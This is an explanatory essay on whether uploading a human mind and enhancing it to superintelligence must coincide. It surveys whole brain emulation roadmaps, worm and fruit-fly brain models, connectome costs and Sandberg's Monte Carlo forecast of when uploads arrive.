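# Whether uploading a mind and enhancing it to superintelligence must happen together

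## What uploading and enhancement are, and what "together" could mean

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. Enhancement is any change that raises a mind's abilities, and its extreme result would be superintelligence, which means ability far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. Nobody has uploaded a human being or enhanced one to anything near that degree, but people who write about the long-run future of intelligence often discuss the two as if they were one event. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) expects that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their brains, either by replacing the parts over time or by scanning the brain, loading the result into a computer and "then enhancing the resulting processes". The enhancement could come hours or centuries after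 the upload. The two could also happen together, if the replacement parts work better than the originals from the start.

### Uploading

Most discussions of uploading assume whole brain emulation, which involves scanning a brain, building a model of its parts and running the model. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces the original's outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them for the same internal reasons, down to a chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may write exactly as the diarist does, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

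An upload is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The diary model doesn't meet this definition, and neither does brain-inspired AI, which uses principles learned from brains without copying any particular person. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to an early chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), mentions an intermediate case, low-fidelity emulations that are humanlike in general but aren't anyone in particular.

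Chalmers describes three ways to make an upload. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model; the brain does not survive. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each learn to imitate one neuron, take its place and move on to the next, until no biological neurons remain. Nondestructive uploading would need a scanner fine enough to record a living brain and leave it intact, and Chalmers did not see such technology coming soon. A forum memo from 2026, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, suggests that physical limits may prevent it, because distinguishing individual synapses takes a resolution of about 15 nanometres and functional MRI reaches about 100 micrometres, several thousand times too coarse.

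All of this is a long way off for humans. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete wiring diagrams for the adult fruit fly, while the largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, with 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells fully checked. The Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer* calls a human brain running on a computer plausible within the next few decades but rules it out for the next few years.

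The question assumes that a computer could run a mind, which some philosophers and scientists deny. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) lists J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, who argued that no computer could fully reproduce human thought, and John Searle and Ned Block, who argued that even a successful emulation might have no mind. Others, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, question whether the right organisation is enough for conscious experience, which may need living tissue.

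These objections have different consequences. If Penrose is right, there will be no uploads on ordinary computers to enhance. If Searle is right, there could still be systems that behave as uploads would, and one could still ask how soon superintelligent behaviour would follow, but the systems might not be conscious, in which case there would be nobody in them to benefit. In a survey of 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) found a median probability of 90% that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience. They warn that their sample probably has too many people who find such minds likely or important, so the figure is better evidence that experts take the assumption seriously than that it is true. Even a conscious emulation might not be the same person as the original, as *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out, but the order of uploading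 and enhancement does not depend on that.

### Enhancement

Whoever runs an upload can change it in three ways. They can speed it up, so that the same mind runs faster than a biological brain. They can copy it. They can also redesign it, altering how the mind works so that it can do things the original could not do at any speed.

These correspond fairly well to the three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's book, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. Speeding up an upload leads to a speed superintelligence, which does what a human does, only faster. Copying is the obvious way for an upload to become a collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects working together. An upload would need redesign to become a quality superintelligence, which can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans do things that other animals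 cannot.

The match is loosest for copying. A collective improves by gaining members or by being better organised, and copying only adds members. Those members also share the same expertise, so a thousand copies of a tax lawyer add no new areas of knowledge. *Superintelligence 5* also suggests that a fast mind can usually do at least as well as a comparable crowd, because a crowd has to divide the task and communicate. A person whose mind ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one.

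Adding hardware is enough to speed up an upload or run more copies of it. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* describes the economist Robin Hanson's picture of a society of uploads, in which an upload that runs twice as fast needs about twice the computing power and about the same memory. A hundredfold increase in computing power could therefore run one upload at 100 times human speed or, with a hundredfold increase in memory as well, a hundred uploads at ordinary speed. Redesigning an upload also requires someone to know what to change, so no amount of hardware is enough by itself.

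Chalmers treats intelligence and speed as independent, so a mind that only runs faster is no more intelligent than before. Bostrom uses "superintelligence" more broadly, counting a sufficiently fast human mind as one kind. An upload might therefore become superintelligent in Bostrom's sense once it has enough processors, but it would need a redesign to become so in Chalmers's. This difference may disappear in the end, since Bostrom holds that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A fast upload, for example, could spend its extra years working out how to improve itself.

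### Calendar time and subjective time

Those extra years pass only in subjective time, which is time as a sped-up mind lives it. Calendar time is the time that passes in the outside world. Subjective time equals calendar time multiplied by the speed-up, so an upload that runs for one calendar year at 100 times human speed has 100 years of thought.

Bostrom's own examples, reproduced in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), are more extreme. An emulation at 10,000 times human speed writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon (five hours at that speed come to nearly six years), and one at a million times human speed does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. The first uploads may be far slower. The 2026 memo puts early human emulations at no more than about five times real time, at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At five times real time, a century of thought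 would take twenty calendar years and cost between $3.5 billion and $14 billion.

Speed-up also doesn't shorten the time that work spends waiting on physical processes. According to the same memo, neurons in a laboratory dish need one to three months to mature before an experiment can start. For an upload running at 100 times human speed, that wait would be equivalent to 8 to 25 years. Running at that speed cuts the calendar time of a research project that consists of thought and code by a factor of 100, but may hardly shorten one that depends on living cells.

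The two clocks come furthest apart in an argument that Chalmers calls the speed explosion and traces to Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that machine researchers need two subjective years to double the speed of computers, and that they themselves run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three:

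2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Each doubling takes the researchers two full years of work as they experience it, yet an endless series of doublings would fit into four calendar years. Physics rules out an infinite series, as Chalmers says, and Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete. But even a short series would matter. After ten doublings, the researchers would have lived through twenty years while slightly less than four passed outside.

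So the interval between the first working upload and the first superintelligent mind derived from an upload has two lengths, depending on which clock is used. Anyone who predicts a short interval should specify which clock they mean.

### Four meanings of "must happen together"

The claim that uploading and enhancement must happen together can be about concepts, about knowledge, about timing or about what people ought to do.

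The claim that uploading and enhancement must happen together could mean that the concept of one already contains the other. This is false in both directions. An upload could be what Chalmers calls a functional isomorph, a system whose parts play the same causal roles as the parts of the original brain. If it runs at the brain's own speed, it does what the person would have done, no faster and no better, so it is an upload without enhancement. Enhancement is also possible without uploading, and Chalmers lists genetic, pharmacological, surgical and even educational ways of enhancing a brain that stays in its skull. He suspects that anything with a biological core will run into limits of speed and architecture, in which case enhancement all the way to superintelligence would require leaving the brain behind. But that requirement would come from the limits of neurons, not from the concept of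 enhancement.

The claim that whoever learns how to do either uploading or enhancement will thereby have learned how to do the other is harder to dismiss. Chalmers argues against it by asking whether brain emulation is an extendible method, meaning a method of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Sexual reproduction makes human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation seems similar to him because, past a certain point, a better emulation is a closer copy of the same mind. He allows that emulations might help indirectly, because researchers could modify them or learn from them how thinking works.

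How much they would help depends on whether anyone can copy a brain without understanding it. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They expect researchers to find out by building emulations of small animals, comparing them with the originals and fixing what is wrong, which would also teach researchers how brains work. The more the makers of the first human upload have to learn this way, the more of the groundwork for redesign they will already have done.

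"Together" could refer only to timing, meaning that uploading and enhancement would happen one almost immediately after the other, for whatever reason. This claim belongs to the wider debate about takeoff, the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, which people call fast or slow depending on how much calendar time it takes.

Whether uploading and enhancement happen close in time is a separate question from whether they rely on the same knowledge. In one invented case, a laboratory uploads a neuroscientist by copying her brain without any theory of how it works. By then computers are cheap, and the laboratory has a thousand times the computing power that one upload needs (a surplus usually called a hardware overhang). It runs ten copies of her at 100 times human speed, and in six months they do 500 years of work. Before the year ends, they find a redesign that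 makes one of them superintelligent. The enhancement comes within months of the upload, even though the knowledge used to copy her was not enough to produce it. In a second case, the laboratory can copy her only after it has fully worked out the brain's principles. That knowledge is also enough to redesign her as a superintelligence from the day she is uploaded, but a treaty prevents the laboratory from doing so for fifty years.

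Neither version settles whether the treaty was a good idea. That question falls under the claim about prudence or ethics, which says that people ought to join the two steps or keep them apart. One person might want to leave uploads unenhanced until someone knows how to enhance a mind without value drift, which is a change in what the mind cares about that it would have rejected beforehand. Another might think it dangerous or unkind to leave uploads at human level in a world of much more capable machines. The facts about timing matter here in one way, because advice to wait is of little use if nobody can follow it.

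### Four possible orders

If the two steps are separate, they can come in more than one order, and a third party can get there before both:

- Upload first. A person's mind runs on a computer at roughly human ability, and enhancement follows after an interval of some length.
- Enhancement first. People improve their brains while those brains are still biological, and the improved people develop uploading. Chalmers thinks that this kind of enhancement would be at best the opening stage of a rise to superintelligence.
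- Both in one process. Each artificial part outperforms the part of the brain that it replaces, so the person arrives in the computer already enhanced and there is no interval to measure. Chalmers's own version of gradual uploading avoids this by using parts that behave exactly as the old ones did.
- Superintelligent AI before either. A machine that began as nobody's brain gets there first, and people upload or enhance themselves afterwards, if they do so at all.

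Recent forecasts favour the last of these, at least for AI. Of Caviola and Saad's experts, 89% thought computer systems with subjective experience were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the survey as AI that matches or beats humans at almost all economically valuable work. They thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, but that machine-learning systems would most likely be the first to have it. The survey covered conscious computers of every kind, so it is only indirect evidence about uploads. The 2026 memo addresses uploads directly. Its author expects AGI probably within five to ten years and thinks human emulation is decades away without AGI's help. He or shethinks even superintelligent AI would need about a year or more to produce it, because someone would still have to prepare, slice and scan a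 brain. The estimate of decades assumes that funding stays modest until AGI arrives, and the author concedes that funding on the scale AI now receives would change it.

If superintelligent AI comes before uploading, the time between uploading and enhancement would not depend on how long uploads take to improve themselves, because the AI could work out how to enhance them before the first brain is scanned.

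## The Oxford roadmap for copying a brain without understanding it

In May 2007 Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute invited neuroscientists, computing experts and brain-scanning specialists to a two-day meeting in Oxford to work out what it would take to copy a human brain onto a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussions into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, and researchers still use its definitions. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that engineers could copy a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence. If they are right, no one would learn from the first upload how to build a better mind, and enhancing it by redesign would have to wait for separate discoveries.

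### Scanning, interpreting and simulating

The work starts with a destructive scan, which images the preserved brain in thin sections. Most workshop participants thought a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres would be enough, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or a little less.

Software then corrects distortions in the images, traces each cell from one section to the next, finds the synapses and estimates the properties that determine how each part behaves, such as the strength of a synapse. The last step may be the hardest, because an electron microscope shows where a synapse is but reveals little of its chemistry. Researchers therefore have to infer what a synapse does from how it looks, which Sandberg and Bostrom listed as an open problem in 2008.

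Finally, a computer runs the inventory as a model, with a simulated body and surroundings. Simulating the body and surroundings would take several hundred trillion operations a second, a small fraction of what simulating the brain would take.

Sandberg and Bostrom also state the difference between simulation and emulation formally. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its input and O its output:

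x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own rules F and G simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same as the brain's rule f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this definition would probably rule out any emulation of a brain, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and two chaotic systems that start in slightly different states soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does things the original might have done.

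The roadmap's central assumption is that f, which nobody could write down for a whole brain, breaks up into a vast number of small rules, one for how each part changes in response to the parts it interacts with. To copy the brain, engineers would need only the rule for each type of part, the present state of every part and a list of the connections. They wouldn't need to know why the parts are arranged as they are. Suppose people can combine ideas only because groups of neurons fire in rhythm. A model with accurate neurons and connections would produce the rhythm even if its makers had never heard of it.

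Copying a brain without understanding it works only if there is some scale below which the details stop mattering. Someone who writes software to imitate an old computer can ignore the currents in its transistors, because only the ones and zeros affect what it does. Turbulent water has no such cut-off, because small eddies keep changing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if brains are like turbulent water in this respect, whole brain emulation is not feasible.

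### Eleven levels of detail

The cut-off was unknown in 2008 and still is. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore estimated the demands of emulating one human brain in real time at eleven levels of detail.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | No estimate | No estimate |
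| 2. Brain regions | Which regions connect to which | 0.00003 | No estimate |
| 3. Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking network | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a cell | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
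| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, gene expression | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states that proteins take when they bind together | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell they are | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | The position of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate | No estimate |

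Each processing figure is the product of three numbers. A model at the level of electrophysiology divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments and spends about 1,000 operations on each, 10,000 times a second, for a total of 10²² operations a second. For the spiking network, the same calculation (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations, 1,000 updates a second) gives 10¹⁹, ten times the printed figure. The error hardly matters next to the other uncertainties. In his Asimov Press essay, Max Schons, one of the scientists behind the 2025 report on brain emulation, also arrives at about 10¹⁹ for a human brain made of the simplest neurons.

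In an informal poll, most workshop participants placed the necessary detail somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought that at least the first emulations might have to include protein complexes. Even the consensus covers a ten-million-fold range in processing requirements. Sandberg later modelled how such uncertainties affect when uploads arrive and how fast they run.

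Levels further down the table require more computing power but less understanding of the brain. Molecules obey well-known mechanics, so someone who modelled every molecule in a brain would need no theory of memory. A map of the connections between brain regions would fit into 30 megabytes, but making it think would require knowing what each region computes. Computing power can therefore substitute for understanding, though the amount needed eventually becomes absurd.

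Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to be more detailed than later ones, because their makers will not yet know what they can leave out. If an upload at the level of electrophysiology turned out to need only a spiking network, its owners could run it, or copies of it, with about a ten-thousandth of the processing. They would gain a huge speed-up from one fact about neurons, without learning anything about how the person thinks.

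### Porting software that nobody understands

The economist Robin Hanson had made the same bet fourteen years earlier. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares uploading with porting software, which means making a program run on a different kind of machine. A programmer who knows a program's language can translate it line by line without understanding how the whole program works. In Hanson's scenario, researchers do not understand the brain's large-scale organisation, but they have a "good enough" model of how its small units, such as synapses or cells, respond to one another. They identify every unit in a real brain and connect the models in the same way, and the result behaves as the original did. Hanson argues that a good enough model must exist, because physics and biochemistry act locally and brain states survive small disturbances, but he allows that it may be hard to find.

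The comparison also shows why copying a mind is different from redesigning it. Suppose a tax office ports an old program that nobody there understands any more. With almost no further work, the program may run a hundred times faster on new machines, and the office can install a thousand copies. But if the office wants the program to handle a new kind of tax, someone has to find out how it works. Hanson likewise concludes that if neuroscientists understand so little, nobody will be able to modify humans much, and inside they will stay "basically the same sort of people".

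But neuroscientists have less to work with than a programmer porting software. The programmer has a manual for the language and can run the old and new versions side by side. Neuroscientists are still working out the equivalent of that manual for the brain, and after a destructive scan they would have no original to compare with the copy, only any recordings they had made while the brain was alive. Ported programs often fail at first. Hanson expects early uploads to fail too, perhaps because they get the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, and to go mad or attempt suicide. A programmer might be able to fix a faulty port by checking each line against the manual, but might instead have to learn what the program was supposed to do.

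### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with some 300 neurons, should be the easiest test. In 1986, after 15 years of work, White and colleagues published a map of its wiring pieced together from several animals. The map includes about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate, but nobody has yet built a complete emulation of the worm.

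OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, illustrates why. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the modellers had the worm's wiring, but experimenters had electrically measured only a small subset of its ion channels, so the modellers had to infer the rest from related channels in other species. Signals in the model also ran only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm could crawl but could not feel what it touched.

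BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, closes that loop by feeding the simulated worm's senses back into its neurons. The worm crawls in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. The modellers took the shapes and connections of its 136 neurons from anatomical data. They checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings and extended the results to others with similar functions. They then used optimisation to adjust the synapses' properties until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

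The wiring matters in this model, since the worm's forward movement suffered when the team removed the synapses or gap junctions. But BAAIWorm is weak evidence that wiring plus local rules is enough, because the modellers tuned the synapses to give roughly the right activity. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of this kind often don't determine a unique set of values. Another set might have fitted just as well, and a worm simulated with it might behave differently in situations nobody had recorded.

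Randi and colleagues (2023) found more direct evidence that the worm's wiring leaves something out. They used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because worm neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, small signalling molecules, and Zanichelli and colleagues know of no worm model that includes them. A further problem for copying one particular worm is that two genetically identical worms of the same age can differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, and nobody knows how much of that difference matters.

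Simeon and colleagues (2024) took almost the opposite approach. They trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without modelling the biophysics. The best of these networks can predict a worm's neural activity for about 20 seconds. Doubling the data cuts the error of one type of network by a factor of about 1.57. At that rate, predicting roughly two minutes of activity would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. This is simulation in the roadmap's sense, because the networks' internal rules need not match the worm's.

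### The fruit fly

Copying without understanding has done better in the fruit fly. The FlyWire project mapped an adult fly's brain of about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. People spent 33 person-years checking the map, or about 19 minutes per neuron. Earlier modellers had worked with about 15% of the neurons and guessed connections from how close together the cells lay.

In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a simple model on the full map. According to the Asimov Press essay, they fed artificial sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. The model calculated each neuron's firing rate from its inputs, the strength of its connections and whether those connections excited or inhibited it. The activity resembled recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and of grooming.

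The wiring showed which neurons connect but not whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours, so the model relied on a machine-learning system that predicts which neurotransmitter each neuron uses. The researchers also silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere with the feeding response. Even so, this is the best evidence so far for the roadmap's assumption, because the feeding response emerged from the connections without anyone first writing a theory of feeding into the model. The evidence is narrow, though, since the model can't fly, court or learn.

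A wiring map does not show how strongly one neuron affects another in a living fly. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) propose to measure this by stimulating neurons, using the map to choose which pairs to test. About 0.01% of neuron pairs are in synaptic contact, so testing only those would cut the number of possible effects to measure from about 20 billion to about 2 million. This approach assumes that neurons have little direct effect on cells they don't synapse with, an assumption Randi and colleagues found unreliable in the worm.

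In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model of a fly brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and produced several behaviours. Eon's announcement, reprinted by Human Progress as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, stated that the earlier bodiless model had predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. After a few days of publicity, Eon was more careful in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calling the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and a first step.

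Eon built its virtual fly mostly from other laboratories' work. It took the brain's wiring from the published FlyWire map and the body from an existing simulator called NeuroMechFly, and ran the body in a standard physics engine. The FlyWire map covers the brain but not the nerve cord below it, which contains the circuits that directly move the legs. Something other than the mapped wiring has to turn the brain's output into steps, so how well the virtual fly walks is weak evidence of how faithful its brain is. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested a harder test for insects, which was to train the animal before scanning it and then check whether the copy remembers the training. A copy that passed would be much closer to an upload than one that only behaves as flies generally do.

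### Mice and the cost of a connectome

No one has yet mapped the whole wiring of a mouse brain. The largest piece mapped in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The same project recorded activity from this tissue while the mouse was alive, which makes the data unusually valuable. Existing models cover regions of the brain, such as a column of about 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex. To build detailed models of the cortex, modellers have to estimate even the wiring, using algorithms to infer many of the connections.

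A full map may soon become affordable. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and that human proofreading would cost another $7 to $21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, and the whole project could take up to 17. Schons now thinks it could take about five years and $100 million. He gives three reasons:

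- Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses.
- Protein barcodes, from the nonprofit E11 Bio, give each neuron its own colour and make it easier to trace.
- Google's software PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

The last of these would cut Wellcome's proofreading bill to between roughly $90 million and $260 million. That could use up the new budget and leave nothing for imaging, so the $100 million estimate also depends on large savings from the other two methods. Later in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which seems a safer estimate. Proofreading alone currently costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, while a $100 million budget would allow about $1.40 per neuron for all the work.

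Schons expects the first human connectome to cost around $100 billion, based on scaling up by a factor of about 1,000. Images of a human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would take up more than two zettabytes, over 2,000 times as much as images of a mouse brain. The best compression methods can shrink such data by a factor of up to 128.

Those are problems of scale, and money could solve them. Recording a living human brain is harder. The best optical methods follow about a million neurons at 20 readings a second. A full human recording would have to follow 86 billion neurons at about 200 readings a second, which is some 860,000 times as much data, and light doesn't reach most of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this gap to last. Anyone building a human emulation would have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably.

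Sandberg and Bostrom guessed in 2008 that computing power and money for scanning facilities were most likely to hold back large simulations. Computing has turned out to be the lesser problem. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed. But they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. They showed that a computer can hold a network of human size, but the data needed to make such a network match a real brain is still missing.

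Schons also expects modellers to pool data from many brains, so that the first human emulations will be generic. Their owners could start trying to enhance them before anyone had uploaded a particular person.

### If copying needs understanding after all

Every team that has modelled a nervous system has needed something beyond its wiring. Whether this shortens the time between uploading and superintelligence depends on what is missing.

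The knowledge missing from models of the worm and the fly has mostly been local. Modellers don't know the strength of a synapse, the ion channels in a membrane or the effect of a neuropeptide. A laboratory that measured all of these would know the parts far better but still couldn't explain how a worm decides to turn. Sandberg and Bostrom predicted roughly this. They concede that emulation needs "some functional understanding", if only to tell which data matter, but they expect this to be broad knowledge of small-scale processes, far short of a theory of thought.

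The makers of the first upload could know even less about brains than the roadmap assumed. For large brains, Zanichelli and colleagues plan to measure both structure and activity in small animals, build a model that predicts activity from structure, and apply it to mammals, where researchers can get only the structure. That model could well be an artificial neural network, in which case even the description of how the brain's parts work might exist only as millions of numbers that no person can interpret.

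Repairing a faulty copy could take much more understanding. Suppose an early human emulation speaks fluently but cannot plan a week ahead. The fault lies somewhere among about 10¹⁵ connections. If the engineers can't find it by checking the parts one by one, they will have to learn how people plan, at least well enough to see where the process breaks down. If they had to do the same for memory, attention and judgement before the copy worked, they would end up with a fairly complete theory of human thinking. They could then start on a redesign at once, like the imagined laboratory that had to work out the brain's principles before it could copy its neuroscientist, and the interval between uploading and enhancement could be very short.

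Even that theory might not be enough for superintelligence. A mechanic can restore an engine without being able to design a more powerful one. Engineers repairing an emulation can compare it with healthy people, but they would have no working superintelligence to compare a redesign with.

Judging by the models built so far, researchers seem to lack mainly the local kind of knowledge, which favours Sandberg and Bostrom's view that copying and redesign are separate problems. But the successful models reproduce only a worm's crawling and a fly's feeding. The fly model does not learn at all, and human intelligence depends on learning more than on almost anything else. If copying a brain without understanding it fails anywhere, it may well fail at learning, and no existing model is good enough to show whether it does.

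### Objections from Mandelbaum and Jaeger

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Mandelbaum asks whether copying a brain's wiring would be enough to copy its mind. He grants that every mental event is a physical event, and he dismisses the worry that minds need bodies, since anyone who could copy a whole brain could surely attach a simulated body to it. He is unsure which properties of the brain must be copied. A belief seems to be defined by how perception causes it and how it combines with desires to produce action, so a copy with the right connections could plausibly have it. The experience of seeing green does not seem to be defined in this way. Whether the wiring is enough for experience depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and the leading theories disagree. If finer chemical detail matters too, Mandelbaum thinks the path to emulation is much less clear, and if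 a copy must match the brain molecule for molecule, he thinks it is out of reach for decades at least.

He is right about the wiring, as the worm experiments suggest, but Sandberg and Bostrom never proposed copying the wiring alone. The range their workshop favoured includes synapse states and may extend to ion channels and neurotransmitter concentrations. If emulation required more chemistry, it would move further down the table and become more expensive. That would probably lengthen the interval between copying and redesign, since the first uploads would be too expensive to speed up or copy in large numbers. It would not shorten the interval, because the finer levels require more computing and less theory.

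Mandelbaum's doubt about experience, like Searle's, leaves the timing open. He himself allows that an emulation might lead to superintelligence without preserving the person.

Jaeger's objection, in Flux's *The myth of mind uploading* (2026), is more sweeping. Jaeger puts the probability of uploading at "basically zero", even if the engineering problems turn out to be solvable. Uploading requires the mind to be separable from the body, and Jaeger thinks only people who already believe the mind is a computation will accept that it is. In Jaeger's view, they describe a "continuous tangle" of chemical, electrical and mechanical events as a set of discrete steps, then mistake the description for the mind itself. Jaeger adds that no experiment could test whether the mind is a computation. The essay contrasts the mind with a wooden ship, whose planks are replaceable because each is a separate piece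 with a definite shape and place.

Part of the answer depends on what the copy is for. A computer model of a calculator gives correct sums, even though a model of a storm makes nothing wet. If proving theorems and planning are more like doing sums, a good enough emulation of the brain could do them, whether or not it felt anything. Sandberg and Bostrom claim no more than this for most of their levels of success. They argue that an emulation able to do a person's job would not require any strong assumption about the nature of mind.

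The contrast with the ship is harder to answer, because Hanson's argument does need the brain to have separate parts, as a ship has planks. Those parts must have a limited number of ways to affect one another, and if the brain can't be divided like this, there is nothing to port. But experiments can test this, unlike the claim about experience. Signals in Randi's worms did travel outside the wiring, as Jaeger might have expected, yet the researchers could still trace them from one neuron to another and measure them.

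## Sandberg's model of when uploading arrives and how fast the first uploads run

The first upload requires a scanner, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, and a computer to run it. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, a working paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, estimated when all three would be ready. The order in which they arrive affects the interval between uploading and superintelligence more than the dates do. If the computers are ready decades before the rest, the first upload could run very fast from its first day.

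### A hundred thousand possible futures

A Monte Carlo model replaces a single best guess with many random draws. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, each in five steps:

1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs, centred on electrophysiology with a spread of about one level. The 2008 roadmap then gives the computing power required.
2. Draw a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely.
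3. Draw a future for the price of computing, by resampling historical data and fitting a curve that eventually levels off. The hardware is ready once the budget buys enough of it to run one emulation at human speed.
4. Draw a year within the next 30 in which large-scale research begins. Scanning typically takes another ten years or so, while the time for neuroscience varies much more widely, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
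5. Take the latest of the three dates. Uploading arrives then.

Sandberg also ran the model with an older set of prices, and with a curve that never levels off.

| Price of computing | Median arrival | Middle half of dates | Computing never suffices | Last to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, main data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Computing 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Levels off, older data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Computing 32%, neuroscience 51%, scanning 17% |
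| Exponential growth without limit | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Never happens | Computing in most cases |

The dates leave out the scenarios in which uploading never arrives. In the main version, uploading arrives before 2040 in only 2.4% of the remaining scenarios. The curve that assumes growth without limit gives the latest dates because it follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000.

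Sandberg seems to understate how much the alternative versions of his model matter when he writes that they don't change his conclusions drastically. The third version moves the median by half a century and nearly always makes computing the last technology to arrive, which changes what the first uploads would be like. Elsewhere he acknowledges that the output is largely a combination of his own guesses. He also assumes that neuroscientists will eventually learn to turn scans into working models, because he saw no way to estimate the chance that they won't.

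### What has changed since 2014

These dates come from a 2014 forecast, and several of its inputs have since changed. Sandberg has called the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues the most useful quantitative update to the roadmap he has seen.

Scanning has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 in the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

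Sandberg's model capped the computing budget at $1 billion, but SpaceX now plans to spend more than $74 billion on two supercomputing campuses, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). The research group Epoch AI found that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, as ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports. Some of that growth comes from buyers spending more, so it doesn't show that a dollar buys 2.5 times as much computing power each year. But an upload project with access to supercomputers this expensive would reach its hardware target earlier than Sandberg's budgets allow.

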